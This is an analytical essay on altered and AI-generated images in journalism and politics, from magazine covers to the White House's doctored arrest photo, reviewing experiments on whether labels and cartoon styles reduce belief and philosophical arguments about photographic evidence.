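Newsweek, which had come out of the Simpson affair well, got into trouble over a cover in March 2005. Martha Stewart, the television homemaker and businesswoman, was about to finish a prison sentence that arose from a suspicious share sale. The cover showed her parting a curtain beside the words "Martha's Last Laugh: After Prison She's Thinner, Wealthier & Ready for Prime Time." CNN Money (2005), summarising a New York Times report, said it looked like a real full-length photograph of Stewart a few pounds lighter.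 The magazine had put her head on the body of a model photographed separately in a Los Angeles studio.

CBS News reported that the disclosure was on page 3, where the credits read "Cover: Photo illustration by Michael Elins", followed by a separate credit for the head shot. Lynn Staley, an assistant managing editor, argued that anybody who knew Stewart's situation would realise that she could not have posed for it from a prison cell. But someone glancing at a newsstand would have to remember that Stewart was in prison and then conclude that the picture was impossible, even though magazines do hold photographs for later use and she was about to be released. Stranahan, who covered the press for the Columbia Journalism Review, wrote that the picture "sure fooled us".

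Newsweek's headline claimed that Martha Stewart was thinner, and the cover picture appeared to prove it, though the waist was someone else's. The National Press Photographers Association called the cover "a major ethical breach" in a statement reprinted in *NPPA Calls Newsweek's Martha Stewart Cover "A Major Ethical Breach"* (Goldstein, 2005). Its president said that the page 3 credit was not fair disclosure. John Long, who chaired its ethics committee, went further and said that no caption could make up for a visual lie: "If it looks real, then in a news context it better be real." Newsweek said that it had not meant to fool anyone and regretted any false impression.

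Long and the association's president objected to different things. Newsweek could have fixed the problem with the credit's position by printing "photo illustration" in large letters across the cover. But if Long was right, no label would have been enough and the magazine needed a caricature. We can't tell from the Stewart cover which objection was right, because Newsweek never tried a prominent label, though Newsday came closer to trying one.

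### A lonely president and a crying child

In June 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, The Economist put Barack Obama on its cover with the words "The damage beyond the spill". He stands alone on a Louisiana beach with his head bowed and an oil rig behind him. The original photograph, by Larry Downing of Reuters, shows him between Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral in charge of the federal response, and Charlotte Randolph, a local official. The magazine cropped out Allen and erased Randolph.

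The cover had no label, and readers who hadn't seen the original photograph couldn't tell that it had been altered. After the New York Times reported the change, deputy editor Emma Duncan explained that she had wanted readers to focus on Obama, not to make him look isolated. She said the damage in the headline was to business in America, not to Obama. She also pointed out that The Economist often altered its cover photographs, sometimes as an obvious joke. Earlier that year it had edited a bandage onto Obama's head for a story on health care.

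The bandage was absurd enough to need no label, but the empty beach was believable. Most press codes would allow cropping one person out and forbid erasing the other, yet both edits contributed to the false impression that Obama was alone. A label would have warned readers that the photograph had been edited, but they might still have believed he was alone unless it added that he had been talking to two people.

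Time's cover of 2 July 2018 had nearly the reverse problem. It shows a small girl in a pink top sobbing against a plain red background while Donald Trump looks down at her, next to the words "Welcome to America". The image was obviously a composite, and Time credited it as a photo illustration. The girl came from a real photograph that John Moore of Getty Images had taken in Texas three weeks earlier, while border agents searched her mother, who had brought her from Honduras.

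The girl had not been separated from her mother, as her father and American officials confirmed. Readers assumed she had been because the Trump administration was then separating thousands of children from their parents at the border. Time corrected an online article that had described agents carrying her away screaming, but it stood by the cover on the grounds that the photograph had become a symbol of the debate.

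That defence has some merit, because the policy was real even if the girl was a bad example of it. But the cover met the press codes' standards for photo illustrations, whether they require a label, an obvious invention or both, and it still left many readers with a false belief about a particular child. Those codes cover how a picture is made, so avoiding this error required an ordinary fact-check, like one a magazine would give a sentence claiming that agents had taken this girl from her mother.

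### Campaigns and a charity

Outside newsrooms, no picture desk checks an image before the audience sees it. In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, posted a video attacking Trump for his closeness to Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser during the Covid pandemic. One frame showed six pictures of the two men together, with the words "real life Trump". Three were genuine photographs. The other three, in which Trump hugs and kisses Fauci, came from an image generator.

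The campaign did not label the fake images. A patient viewer could have found clues, such as gibberish on a White House sign, but the frame passed quickly, and the genuine photographs made the fakes more believable. The news agency AFP identified the fakes, and Twitter attached a note to the post. DeSantis's side replied that Trump had shared fake pictures too, including one of the governor riding a rhinoceros. This was a poor defence because the hug was much more believable than the rhinoceros ride.

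In spring 2023, Amnesty International posted photorealistic AI-generated images to mark two years since mass protests in Colombia, where its researchers had documented police abuse. One image showed police dragging away a woman draped in the national flag. Amnesty labelled the images as AI-generated in small text, and said it had avoided photographs so that the authorities could not identify and punish real protesters.

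Viewers noticed the flag's stripes were in the wrong order. Photojournalists objected that people had risked their safety to take genuine pictures of these events, and that an organisation whose work depends on evidence should not put fakes beside its findings. Amnesty removed the images. Its concern for the protesters was legitimate, but a drawing would have concealed their faces just as well, and nobody would have mistaken it for evidence. A drawing would also have avoided the greater risk that a government could point to the fake arrest and suggest the documented ones were fake too.

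In the 2026 midterm season, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The words "AI Generated" appear in tiny capitals in the bottom right corner, and The American Prospect (2026) warned that many voters might miss them and believe that he had recorded the video. Like Newsday, the committee invented a scene around real material and put the explanation where few people would look.

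Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has used generated pictures more openly. In 2025 he ran a long parody of Trump's social media style, with AI images of himself and his opponents. In early October he posted videos of Vice President JD Vance. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes the Vance in them as "cartoonishly oafish", and viewers could tell from the exaggeration that the videos weren't real. That week Andrew Cuomo, who was running for mayor of New York, released an advertisement in which an AI version of him drove a subway train and washed the windows of a skyscraper. His rival Zohran Mamdani suggested that a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one. The glossy scenes fooled hardly anyone.

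CJR sees some inconsistency in Newsom, who signed a law in 2024 requiring platforms to remove deceptive altered content during elections. That criticism seems weak for the Vance videos, because the law was aimed at deception and a viewer who can see that Vance is a cartoon has not been deceived. CJR's broader worry is that politicians who make harmless fakes get audiences used to fakes in general. This is a stronger objection, because even a picture that deceives no one can add to that effect.

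### The White House arrest photograph

The clearest recent failure was an altered arrest photograph posted by the White House. On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest against immigration enforcement that interrupted a church service. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest at 10:21 a.m., in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. At 10:54 the White House account posted a version altered so that she appears to be sobbing. The American Prospect reports that the alteration also darkened her skin, as Mahurin had darkened Simpson's.

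The White House did not label the picture as altered. The text on it called Levy Armstrong a "far-left agitator", and the rest looked like an ordinary arrest photograph from an official source. Her lawyer, who was present, said she had been calm throughout, and she released her own video of the arrest the next day (Fortune, 2026).

Most people who saw only the second post could not tell that the picture had been altered. The Associated Press compared the two pictures in a fact-check, The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026). The badge on the person behind Levy Armstrong hangs in the same position in both, and the same lights shine through the curtain, so they cannot be two photographs from different moments. As in the Simpson case, the proof was an unaltered copy that someone else had happened to publish.

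Software was less helpful. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) ran the picture through Google's checker for SynthID, an invisible watermark. The tool first reported that someone had altered the image with Google's AI, but in a later test it labeled the same image authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Without Noem's post, the public would have had to weigh the White House's word against that of a defendant and her lawyer, at least until the video appeared.

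Officials did not apologise, and Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote that "the memes will continue". In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell, said that calling the picture a "meme" looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke, like the administration's earlier cartoons. He found its purpose much more ambiguous than theirs. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House team, said that people who live online would recognise a meme instantly. He added that their grandparents might not, but would ask about the picture because it looked real. By his account, the realism helped the White House by making the post spread further.

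The picture could also have affected a court case, because the government that published it was prosecuting the woman it showed. One defence lawyer told The Intercept that some people might read her tears as guilt. Another did not expect any judge to impose a serious penalty over the picture. The wider prosecution over the church protest was still going on in August, when a judge ordered prosecutors to hand over grand jury records, according to Capital B's *A Federal Judge Is Examining the Justice Department’s Case Against Don Lemon* (2026).

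Some opponents of the immigration raids also made an error. The American Prospect reports that activists circulated pictures of masked officers whom AI had supposedly "unmasked". The software cannot recover the face behind a mask, so it generates a plausible one, which may match a stranger's. Labeling the picture an "AI reconstruction" would do little to help that stranger, since the label might make the picture sound more scientific.

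### What a label or an obvious style would have changed

The table gives a judgement on each case. "Prominent label" means words a viewer would read at the same time as seeing the picture, and "obvious style" means a drawing or exaggeration that nobody would take for a photograph.

| Case | Label that ran | Would a prominent label have cured it? | Would an obvious style have cured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
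| Walski, 2003 | None | No, he hid the change | No, he was supplying news |
| Hajj, 2006 | None | No, he denied the change | No, he was supplying news |
| Newsday skaters, 1994 | Small caption, same page | Perhaps | Yes |
| Time, Simpson, 1994 | Inside page | Only the complaint about a doctored mug shot | Only the same complaint |
| Newsweek, Stewart, 2005 | Page 3 credit | Probably | Yes |
| Economist, Obama, 2010 | None | Partly | Mostly |
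| Time, border child, 2018 | Photo illustration credit | No | No, it was already obvious |
| DeSantis campaign, 2023 | None | Yes, on each fake | Yes |
| Amnesty, 2023 | Small text on the image | Partly | Mostly |
| Newsom parodies, 2025 | Style was the signal | Not needed | Already obvious |
| White House arrest, 2026 | None | The false fact, not the insult | The false fact, not the insult |

In this table, an obviously illustrated style works better than a label, mainly because it can't be separated from the picture or printed on page 3. The comparison also supports the stricter newspaper codes. Newsday, Newsweek and Amnesty all disclosed what they had done, but a rule that also required images to be unmistakably invented would have stopped all three before publication. They would have lost little by following it, since a caricature of Stewart at the curtain could have made Newsweek's point.

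Neither remedy helps when people object to what a picture expresses. Critics of the Simpson picture and the people who defended Levy Armstrong were complaining partly about contempt, which a cartoonist can convey at least as well as a retoucher. The border child is a harder case for anyone who hopes to rely on style, because the false claim came from the choice of subject. A drawing of the same girl, recognisable from a famous photograph, would have been just as misleading.

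The DeSantis campaign and the White House could easily have labeled their pictures or used cartoons, but chose not to. The pictures worked better because people could believe them. Press rules restrain people who answer to an editor and could lose a reputation for accuracy. Walski was penalized within two days, while Dorr faced no such penalty and promised more pictures.

The cases are also a biased sample. Magazines have published thousands of labelled photo illustrations that nobody complained about, and those did not become famous. The well-known cases therefore don't show how often labels fail, or whether readers of the other illustrations understood them or were fooled without finding out.

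## Do labels and unrealistic styles keep people from being misled?

Editors who label a realistic photo illustration assume that readers will notice and understand the label. Those who also want the picture to look absurd or drawn assume that readers won't take an obvious invention as evidence. Researchers can't test either assumption with the famous cases, but they can with an experiment. They can show the same picture to two randomly chosen groups, include a label for only one group, and ask both what they believe.

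Experiments on labels mostly find that they help, though less than their supporters hope. The evidence on unrealistic styles is thinner and mostly indirect.

### Can people spot a generated picture without help?

Labels may matter because viewers often cannot recognise generated pictures by looking. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, had visitors to a website sort 20 pictures into real photographs and images from the generator Midjourney. The 165 participants were right 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and those who tried again improved little. Pavão chose difficult pictures, which lowered the score, but someone trying to deceive voters would also choose pictures that are hard to identify.

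People are somewhat better at recognising AI images that look less realistic. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, Farooq and de Vreese (2025) showed 292 people in Britain a series of pictures for ten seconds each. The pictures had circulated as disinformation or resembled ones that had. Participants who saw only highly realistic pictures recognised the AI images as AI-generated 54 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who saw only less realistic ones.

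About a third of the answers about the less realistic AI images were wrong, even though the researchers had told everyone that some of the pictures were generated. People scrolling through a feed don't get that warning. But people can fail to recognise a generated image and still doubt the claim that comes with it, so this result doesn't mean that a third of viewers would believe a false story. The better experiments measure whether people believe the claim.

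### What a label does to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Some people saw no label, and others saw one in a small banner under the image. After an unrelated, distracting task, they rated on a five-point scale how much they believed the post's main claim.

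Labels reduced belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If the answers followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile, which is a real effect but would hardly change most viewers' minds.

The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, a banner that described the image as generated with artificial intelligence lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while one that called it altered, manipulated or fabricated lowered belief by 0.27. The second experiment separately varied statements about how the image was made and warnings that it could mislead people, and each lowered belief by itself. A banner that combined the AI statement with the warning had the largest effect of any tested, 0.34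 standard deviations, though this was no more than expected from adding their separate effects.

The credit "photo illustration" tells readers how the picture was made but leaves them to work out that the scene never happened. On this evidence, a newspaper would do better to print both facts, for instance "Photo illustration: the two leaders have not arm-wrestled". Wittenberg and colleagues didn't test the traditional press wording, so their study doesn't show whether ordinary readers know what "photo illustration" means.

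The plain AI banner reduced belief but had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share the post. The estimated drops in sharing, 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, could easily be chance. People may therefore stop believing a picture of a governor's arrest and still share it because it is funny or suits their politics. These were stated intentions, though, and people may behave differently on a real platform.

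Some participants admitted they hadn't noticed the banner at first, even though they were looking at a single post in a survey, where a label is easier to notice than at a newsstand or in a fast-moving feed. New York Newsday's caption under the two skaters had the same problem.

A label also has to use words that people understand correctly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of labels. In one, by Epstein and colleagues, people connected "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI content, as intended, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that somebody was trying to mislead them. In the other, Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All ten persuaded people that the content was AI-made or edited, but people trusted some designs more than others.

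The label "manipulated" lowers belief in an image more than "AI-generated" does, but it also implies that the maker meant to deceive, which is a problem for honest satire. An art director whose magazine cover puts a governor on a sinking ocean liner hasn't tried to deceive anyone and could fairly object to the label.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues then tested a plain "AI-Generated" label, placed in the top right corner of the image, on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged 24 posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones, and each half included both true and false claims. Including both is a big improvement on earlier work, because an experiment that uses only misleading pictures can't show whether a label helps people judge or makes them doubt every post that carries it.

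When the claim was false and the image was AI-generated, people rejected the claim 82.1 percent of the time without a label and 84.9 percent of the time with one. Out of a thousand viewers, about 179 would believe the post without a label and 151 would still believe it with one, a difference of 28 people.

### When people know that a video is fake

A viewer can believe a warning that a video is fake and still treat the video as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret, of a fictional local official admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The researchers made a deepfake of each confession and,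 for comparison, a real recording of an actor performing the same script.

Before watching the video, some people read a specific warning that it had been identified as a deepfake. Others in the second experiment read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. After watching it, everyone rated the person's guilt on a seven-point scale and explained the rating. The table gives the share in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

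| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

Another group saw the official's video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, and only 10.4 percent of them judged him guilty because of the video. The unlabelled deepfake raised that figure by about 76 percentage points, and the specific warning reduced the increase by 39 points. By this rough measure, a warning that people had to read before the video, and that was much blunter than most newspaper credits, removed about half of the video's influence.

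To check whether the other half had disbelieved the warning, Clark and Lewandowsky looked only at people who had seen a warning and said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still relied on the confession to find Carter guilty.

The groups in the second experiment had only 34 to 48 people each, and participants knew very little about Carter beyond what was in the video. Because Carter was fictional, some may have answered as they would about a film character, who is guilty in the story even though the actor isn't. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out an explanation like this. A moving, talking person may also be more convincing than a still picture, so their figures can't be assumed to hold for photo illustrations.

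Warnings on the real recording also did harm. The false warning reduced the share of people who relied on the official's genuine confession from 89.7 to 65.8 percent, and a politician caught on a genuine recording could benefit from the same doubt. The general reminder lowered guilt ratings without making people more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It seems to have made them warier of video in general, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such reminders.

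Real politicians can suffer in a similar way. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fabricated videos made people think worse of politicians. Fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe that the footage was real, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage faded within a week, but a video released a few days before an election could still hurt a candidate when people vote.

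Not every such effect is deception. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment with written arguments on four policy questions, including geoengineering and college athletes' pay, in which labeling AI as the author did not make the messages less persuasive. This is not irrational, because learning who wrote an argument doesn't change how good the argument is. Similarly, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made people rate an article as less accurate and lose some interest in the policy it described, but had no significant effect on their support for that policy.

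A photograph differs from an argument because its value as evidence depends on where it came from. If people know that the image of the governor on the ocean liner is invented and still come away more worried about the budget, they have been persuaded by a metaphor. But it is a mistake to conclude that a man took a bribe from a video of his confession that you know is fake. Labels should prevent that mistake, but they have not failed if people are still persuaded by the metaphor.

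### What labels do to the other pictures

Labeling some pictures can change how people judge the unlabeled ones. If a platform marks some false posts, users may assume it has checked the rest and found them accurate. Pennycook and colleagues found this with labels on false news stories and called it the implied truth effect. According to Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation*, adding "verified" labels to reliable material removed the effect in their study.

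If a platform misses most of the fakes, labelling the rest can create more false beliefs than it prevents, even if the effect on each unlabelled picture is smaller than the effect on each labelled one. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 fake pictures are circulating, each seen by 100 people, 30 of whom would believe it. The platform labels ten of the pictures and cuts the number of believers for each from 30 to 20, which prevents 100 false beliefs. If the lack of a label on the other 90 raises the number of believers for each from 30 to 32, that adds 180 false beliefs.

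Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI images carried labels, people more often believed false claims that came with real, unlabelled photographs. A genuine photograph of girls in Guinea-Bissau can still illustrate a false claim about Nigeria, and viewers who rely on AI labels to detect lies will be less wary of it. In the study, people were also less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying AI image was labelled.

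To measure the combined result, the researchers used a score called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), from the theory of how people detect signals in noise:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often can't tell them apart and scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. For comparison, a person who accepts 41 percent of true claims and 24 percent of false ones scores about 0.48, and one who accepts 40 and 25 percent scores about 0.42.

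That difference only just reached statistical significance, and it depends on the mixture of posts. The researchers had trouble finding true claims with realistic AI images, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false posts. Such posts are probably rarer in an ordinary feed, so the label's harm to true claims would probably matter less there. Still, the result doesn't fit the expectation that labels make people think harder. Participants seem to have taken the label to mean "false", although it only described how the picture was made.

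Other studies have also found that labels increase distrust, but they have not found an implied truth effect. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. They assumed that AI had produced the whole story. Altay and Gilardi found no increase in belief in the unlabelled headlines.

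The Debrief reported on an experiment in which more than 400 people read social media posts about science. An AI label made false posts more credible and correct ones less credible. The finding about false posts goes against the much larger experiments on images, perhaps because some readers associate AI with technical competence when the subject is science. It isn't a good reason to expect that a label would make a fake arrest photograph more convincing.

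A campaign might use a labelled AI image to illustrate a true statement, such as that the governor's budget would close nine rural hospitals. The distrust of accurate material would then lead some voters to doubt the closures as well as the picture. The campaign could avoid this with a real photograph of one of the hospitals, or possibly with a drawing, which people don't expect to prove anything.

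### Cartoons, drawings and less realistic pictures

The ideal test of the press's belief about style would show people one false political claim, such as that the governor accepted a suitcase of cash. Some people would see the claim with a photorealistic picture, others with a cartoon of the same scene, and the rest with no picture. Researchers would then measure belief in the claim, feelings about the governor and willingness to share. There is little direct evidence of this kind, and each available study covers only part of the question.

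The most useful experiment on realism is in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025). Guo, Zhong and Hu showed 212 Americans a mix of 20 AI-generated images paired with false headlines, about subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters, and 20 real photographs paired with true headlines. Participants rated each picture's realism before seeing its headline, then rated how much evidence the picture gave for the headline, and later rated their belief in the headline, all from 0 to 10.

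For false headlines, each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29. If that relation held across the scale, a picture rated five points less realistic would be associated with about 1.8 points less belief. Participants rated realism before they saw the headline, so believing the headline can't have raised their realism ratings. But a plausible scene makes both the picture and the headline easier to accept, and the researchers didn't make realistic and unrealistic versions of the same scene, so plausibility could explain part of the link. All the images imitated photographs, so the result applies better to poor fakes than to cartoons.

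Farooq and de Vreese's experiment has a similar limitation. Its measure of realism combined two questions, whether the image looked like a photograph and whether the event could really occur. A photorealistic image of a governor on a sinking liner would score high on the first and low on the second, while a pencil drawing of the governor at his desk would score low on the first and high on the second. The experiment therefore can't show whether viewers are better protected by changing the event, as the Orlando Sentinel's "element of the absurd" does, or by changing the look, as an assistant does when it returns a cartoon.

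Studies that compare photographs with cartoons come from outside politics. Lulu Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Illinois made two versions of brochures that corrected myths about wind energy. The text, colours and layout were identical, but one version had a professional photograph of turbines and the other had a cartoon. *Study shows photos more credible, cartoons more persuasive* (2017) reports that readers found the brochures with photographs more credible, but that the cartoons were more likely to change what people intended to do. Rodriguez thinks readers spent longer on the cartoons because they had to work out the joke.

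The editors at Newport News would have predicted that people would find the cartoons less credible. But if cartoons are also more persuasive in politics, turning a realistic picture into a cartoon won't necessarily make it less influential, and a propagandist may lose little by accepting the cartoon. The comparison is loose because the photographs were attractive views of turbines, while the cartoons made a point. A photograph that appeared to show a politician committing a crime would hold people's attention much better than one of a wind farm.

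Another experiment, *Real, Illustrated, or Cartooned?*, found less difference between styles. Its 492 American participants saw the same farmer in a crop field as a photograph, an AI-generated illustration or an AI-generated cartoon. They gave the farmer similar credibility scores in all three, although most preferred the photograph when asked to choose. This suggests that a drawn style doesn't automatically make viewers discount the message. It doesn't contradict the press's belief, since people can trust a farmer in a cartoon without thinking that the cartoon recorded him.

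*The influence of cartoons on the evaluation of well-known politicians*, a student thesis from Leiden University, describes a large experiment with cartoons of three Dutch party leaders. The cartoons barely changed how much people liked or trusted the leaders or whether they intended to vote for them. This is mildly encouraging for restyling when compared with the reputational damage from deepfakes, but the two studies used different politicians and messages. Well-known leaders are also hard to damage with one cartoon because voters have already seen so many.

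Poor image quality does little to keep viewers from being misled. In PsyPost's *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI generated images on Facebook*, the researcher Miskolczi describes low-quality AI images that drew prayers and encouragement for people who did not exist, if the story was moving enough. Comments don't prove belief, and some may come from fake accounts. Still, an editor or an AI company shouldn't count a sixth finger or garbled lettering as an obviously unrealistic style, because viewers can miss accidental flaws and the next version of the generator may remove them.

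### When people take satire literally

Satire is a good test of whether people can recognize obvious invention, because satirists intend it to be plain and often explain it only on another page. In 2019 the fact-checking site Snopes examined a story from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical website, and the columnist David French complained that the story was "obvious satire". Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* describes the dispute and the work of three communication researchers who had been surveying Americans about such stories. As their title makes clear, not everybody recognizes such stories as satire.

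French had an advantage over many readers because he already knew what The Babylon Bee was. An art director who watched the ocean liner being added to the picture has a similar advantage.

The same researchers, Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019), also tested several kinds of warning on false stories and found that a "satire" label worked unusually well. People were less likely to believe or share stories with the label, and they valued the warning. By contrast, the plain AI banner in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments had no clear effect on sharing. The studies used different material, so the wording may not explain the difference, but it plausibly could. From a "satire" label, readers learn that someone made the story as a joke, so they no longer have to wonder whether the event happened. An "AI-generated" label leaves that question open, because people also use AI to illustrate true stories.

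The satire label also made readers think less of the source. The Babylon Bee can probably accept that, but a newspaper that uses photo illustrations beside its reporting has more to lose. It would be better off with a label such as "illustration", which describes the purpose without suggesting a joke. The experiment doesn't show whether that label would work as well.

### How the three press rules fare

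The rule that a label is enough, as at Hearst, has the weakest support from the evidence. Labels usually lower belief in false claims, so a labelled fake is better than an unlabelled one. But even a specific warning before a deepfake removed only about half of its influence, and in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, most of the viewers who were fooled remained so despite the AI label. Even with a larger and plainer label, Hearst's editors would be relying on words to undo an impression the picture had already made.

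Orlando's rule, that a photo illustration must be both absurd and labelled, has better support, although none of these studies tested the combination. Less realistic pictures are easier to recognise as inventions and are associated with less belief in false headlines. A label that explains the picture's purpose can then help readers who miss the joke. The two safeguards also tend to fail for different people. Someone who skips the label may still notice that the politicians' forearms are oak trunks, while the label may help someone so used to strange pictures online that the forearms don't give the joke away.

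The Washington Post's rule is that a picture shouldn't need a caption to show that it is unreal, and the paper is right not to rely on captions. But an editor applying the rule has to predict what strangers will find obvious, and the readers who believed The Babylon Bee show that such predictions can be wrong. Leaving the label off a pencil cartoon of two leaders arm-wrestling, as the rule allows, is probably harmless. A photorealistic picture of an absurd event is riskier, because everything except the event looks like a news photograph, and a reader who doesn't know the politicians may not realize what is absurd.

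## Do the reasons for the press rule apply to an assistant?

Philosophers have asked why anyone should treat a photograph as evidence, and what happens to genuine photographs once convincing fakes are common. Their answers explain the press's ban on invention better than most press codes do. But the philosophers wrote about cameras, newspapers and forgers, and an AI assistant works differently from all three.

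### Why a photograph counts as evidence

A press photographer may lighten a governor's face but may not paste supporters into the crowd. *Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) isn't about the press, but it offers a good explanation of the difference. Kendall Walton argued that people who look at a photograph of a dead relative literally see that relative. His reasoning, as Cohen and Meskin set it out in *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004), is that a photograph depends on its subject. If your great-grandmother had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would show a smile, whatever the photographer noticed or believed. A realistic painting might have changed too, but only if the painter noticed the smile and chose to paint it.

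Many philosophers reject the idea that we literally see the dead, but others have drawn a point about evidence from Walton's argument, though he wasn't making one himself. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes visiting the ruined temple at Agrigento in Sicily and later seeing Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of it in Berlin. Something in the painting looked wrong to her, and a photograph confirmed that Klenze had rearranged the view to improve the composition. Anyone who relies on a painting has to rely on the painter, whereas a photograph can be good evidence even of things the photographer missed, such as a pickpocket at the edge of the governor's rally.

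Lightening the governor's face in a photograph doesn't stop the picture from depending on how he looked, because if he had scowled, it would still show the scowl. But supporters pasted into the picture would appear whether or not anyone had come.

A picture that an assistant generates from a text prompt depends on the user's words, the model's training and some chance, not on the event it shows. If the governor had spent the evening at home, the same request would still have produced a packed rally. Like a drawing, the picture is no better evidence of the rally than the user's own account. But viewers who mistake it for a photograph will trust it as one. This reason for the press rule therefore applies fully to generated pictures, though it doesn't settle how much responsibility belongs to the company that made the generator.

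### What fakes do to genuine pictures

Rini worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe fakes. She calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", meaning they help keep people honest about public events. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the investigation. More often, people are careful about what they say because somebody might have been filming.

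In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign answered that none of the more than 100 cameras and reporters present had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him grabbing her. Rini expects that once people are used to fake videos, a politician in his position will call both videos fake.

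Her argument is about video and audio. She thinks Photoshop had already weakened the authority of still photographs, and that people coped by asking for a video whenever a photograph looked doubtful. For example, people could check the altered picture the White House posted against Nekima Levy Armstrong's video of her own arrest. Her argument is therefore a weaker reason to restrict still pictures than realistic video, at least while people can still trust video.

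Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the damage as a loss of information. He told Axios (*Philosophers tackle deepfakes*, 2019) that if fakes become cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a governor has taken a bribe in cash. If he has, there is a 20 percent chance that a photograph of it will surface. If he hasn't, there is a 0.1 percent chance that somebody will produce a convincing fake, because it takes a skilled retoucher. A voter who sees such a picture and knows nothing else should then put the chance of a bribe at about 67 percent:

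(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67

Now suppose anyone can make the fake, and the chance of one appearing rises to 5 percent. The same picture should then leave the voter only about 4 percent sure that the governor took the money. A real photograph of the governor taking it would lose most of its value as evidence, though the photographer did nothing wrong.

The size of the loss depends on how common fakes become. If the chance of a fake only doubled, to 0.2 percent, the voter's figure would fall from 67 percent to about 50. In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) use models of animal signalling to make a similar objection to Fallis. They accept that deepfakes may produce more false alarms but argue that the overall threat could still be negligible. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disputes both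 Fallis and Rini, partly because he doubts that the technology is well suited to producing believable political misinformation. That doubt is harder to maintain now that a sentence typed into an assistant can produce a convincing picture.

### Who gains when people doubt real evidence?

In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a response the liar's dividend. A politician gets this benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, which is easier when the public knows that fakes exist.

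*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether this works in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real scandal, or in two of the experiments sometimes watched it, in which one of four former politicians made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In the main comparison, some participants saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story false. The statement either stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays or blamed the politician's opponents. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

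Among people who read written reports, the two kinds of false denial raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a denial. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

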